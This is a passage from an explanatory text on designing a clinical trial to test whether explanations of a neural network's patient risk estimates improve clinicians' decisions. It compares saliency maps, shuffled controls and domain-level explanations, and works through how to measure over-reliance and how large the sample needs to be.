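- the recording and the network's risk estimate
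- the estimate with a saliency map
- the estimate with a saliency map whose scores have been shuffled
- the estimate with a domain-level explanation that has passed a faithfulness test
- the estimate with an equally fluent description of the patient that is true but names patterns the network doesn't use.

The last condition is needed because a clear clinical summary could help a doctor even if it explained nothing about the network. If such a summary worked as well as the real domain-level explanation, the benefit would come from the summary and not from knowing what the network did.

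A computer assigns the condition at random for each clinician and case, so that every case appears equally often in every condition. Each clinician sees a case only once, which prevents the practice effect in the insulin study. Everyone first practises with both kinds of explanation, because some will never have seen an importance score.

The researchers need to measure at least three things. For decision quality, they count missed patients and unnecessary visits, with costs they have set in advance. They also record the time per case. Over-reliance is the tendency to repeat the network's mistakes because it made them:

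over-reliance = share of the network's errors that clinicians repeat when they see its output − share they make without seeing it

Suppose the network misses 50 patients who need a visit. Clinicians miss 20 of them when working alone and 30 when they see the network's estimate. Over-reliance is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points. A good explanation would reduce over-reliance without making clinicians reject more of the network's correct warnings. Clinicians' confidence is worth recording too, but an increase shouldn't count as a success.

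The trial would need about 1,250 decisions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level. That would take 125 clinicians judging 60 cases each. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same clinician or about the same patient tend to be similar. By comparison, the main insulin experiment had eight clinicians and 40 cases in each condition.

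Over-reliance is harder to measure because it can occur only when the network is wrong. If the network is wrong in a fifth of cases, each condition has 250 relevant decisions, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. Including more cases that the network gets wrong would help, but clinicians might then trust it less than they would on a real ward.

Researchers could run a pilot to check that the cases have clear answers. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the researchers piloted six simulated sepsis cases with doctors and found 93% agreement with their own ratings of which recommendations were safe.

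Past recordings can't show how a patient would have responded to a different treatment, so this trial would test only whether explanations help clinicians judge a warning. To find out whether explanations also help them choose a treatment, researchers would have to follow patients whose clinicians received different kinds of explanation.
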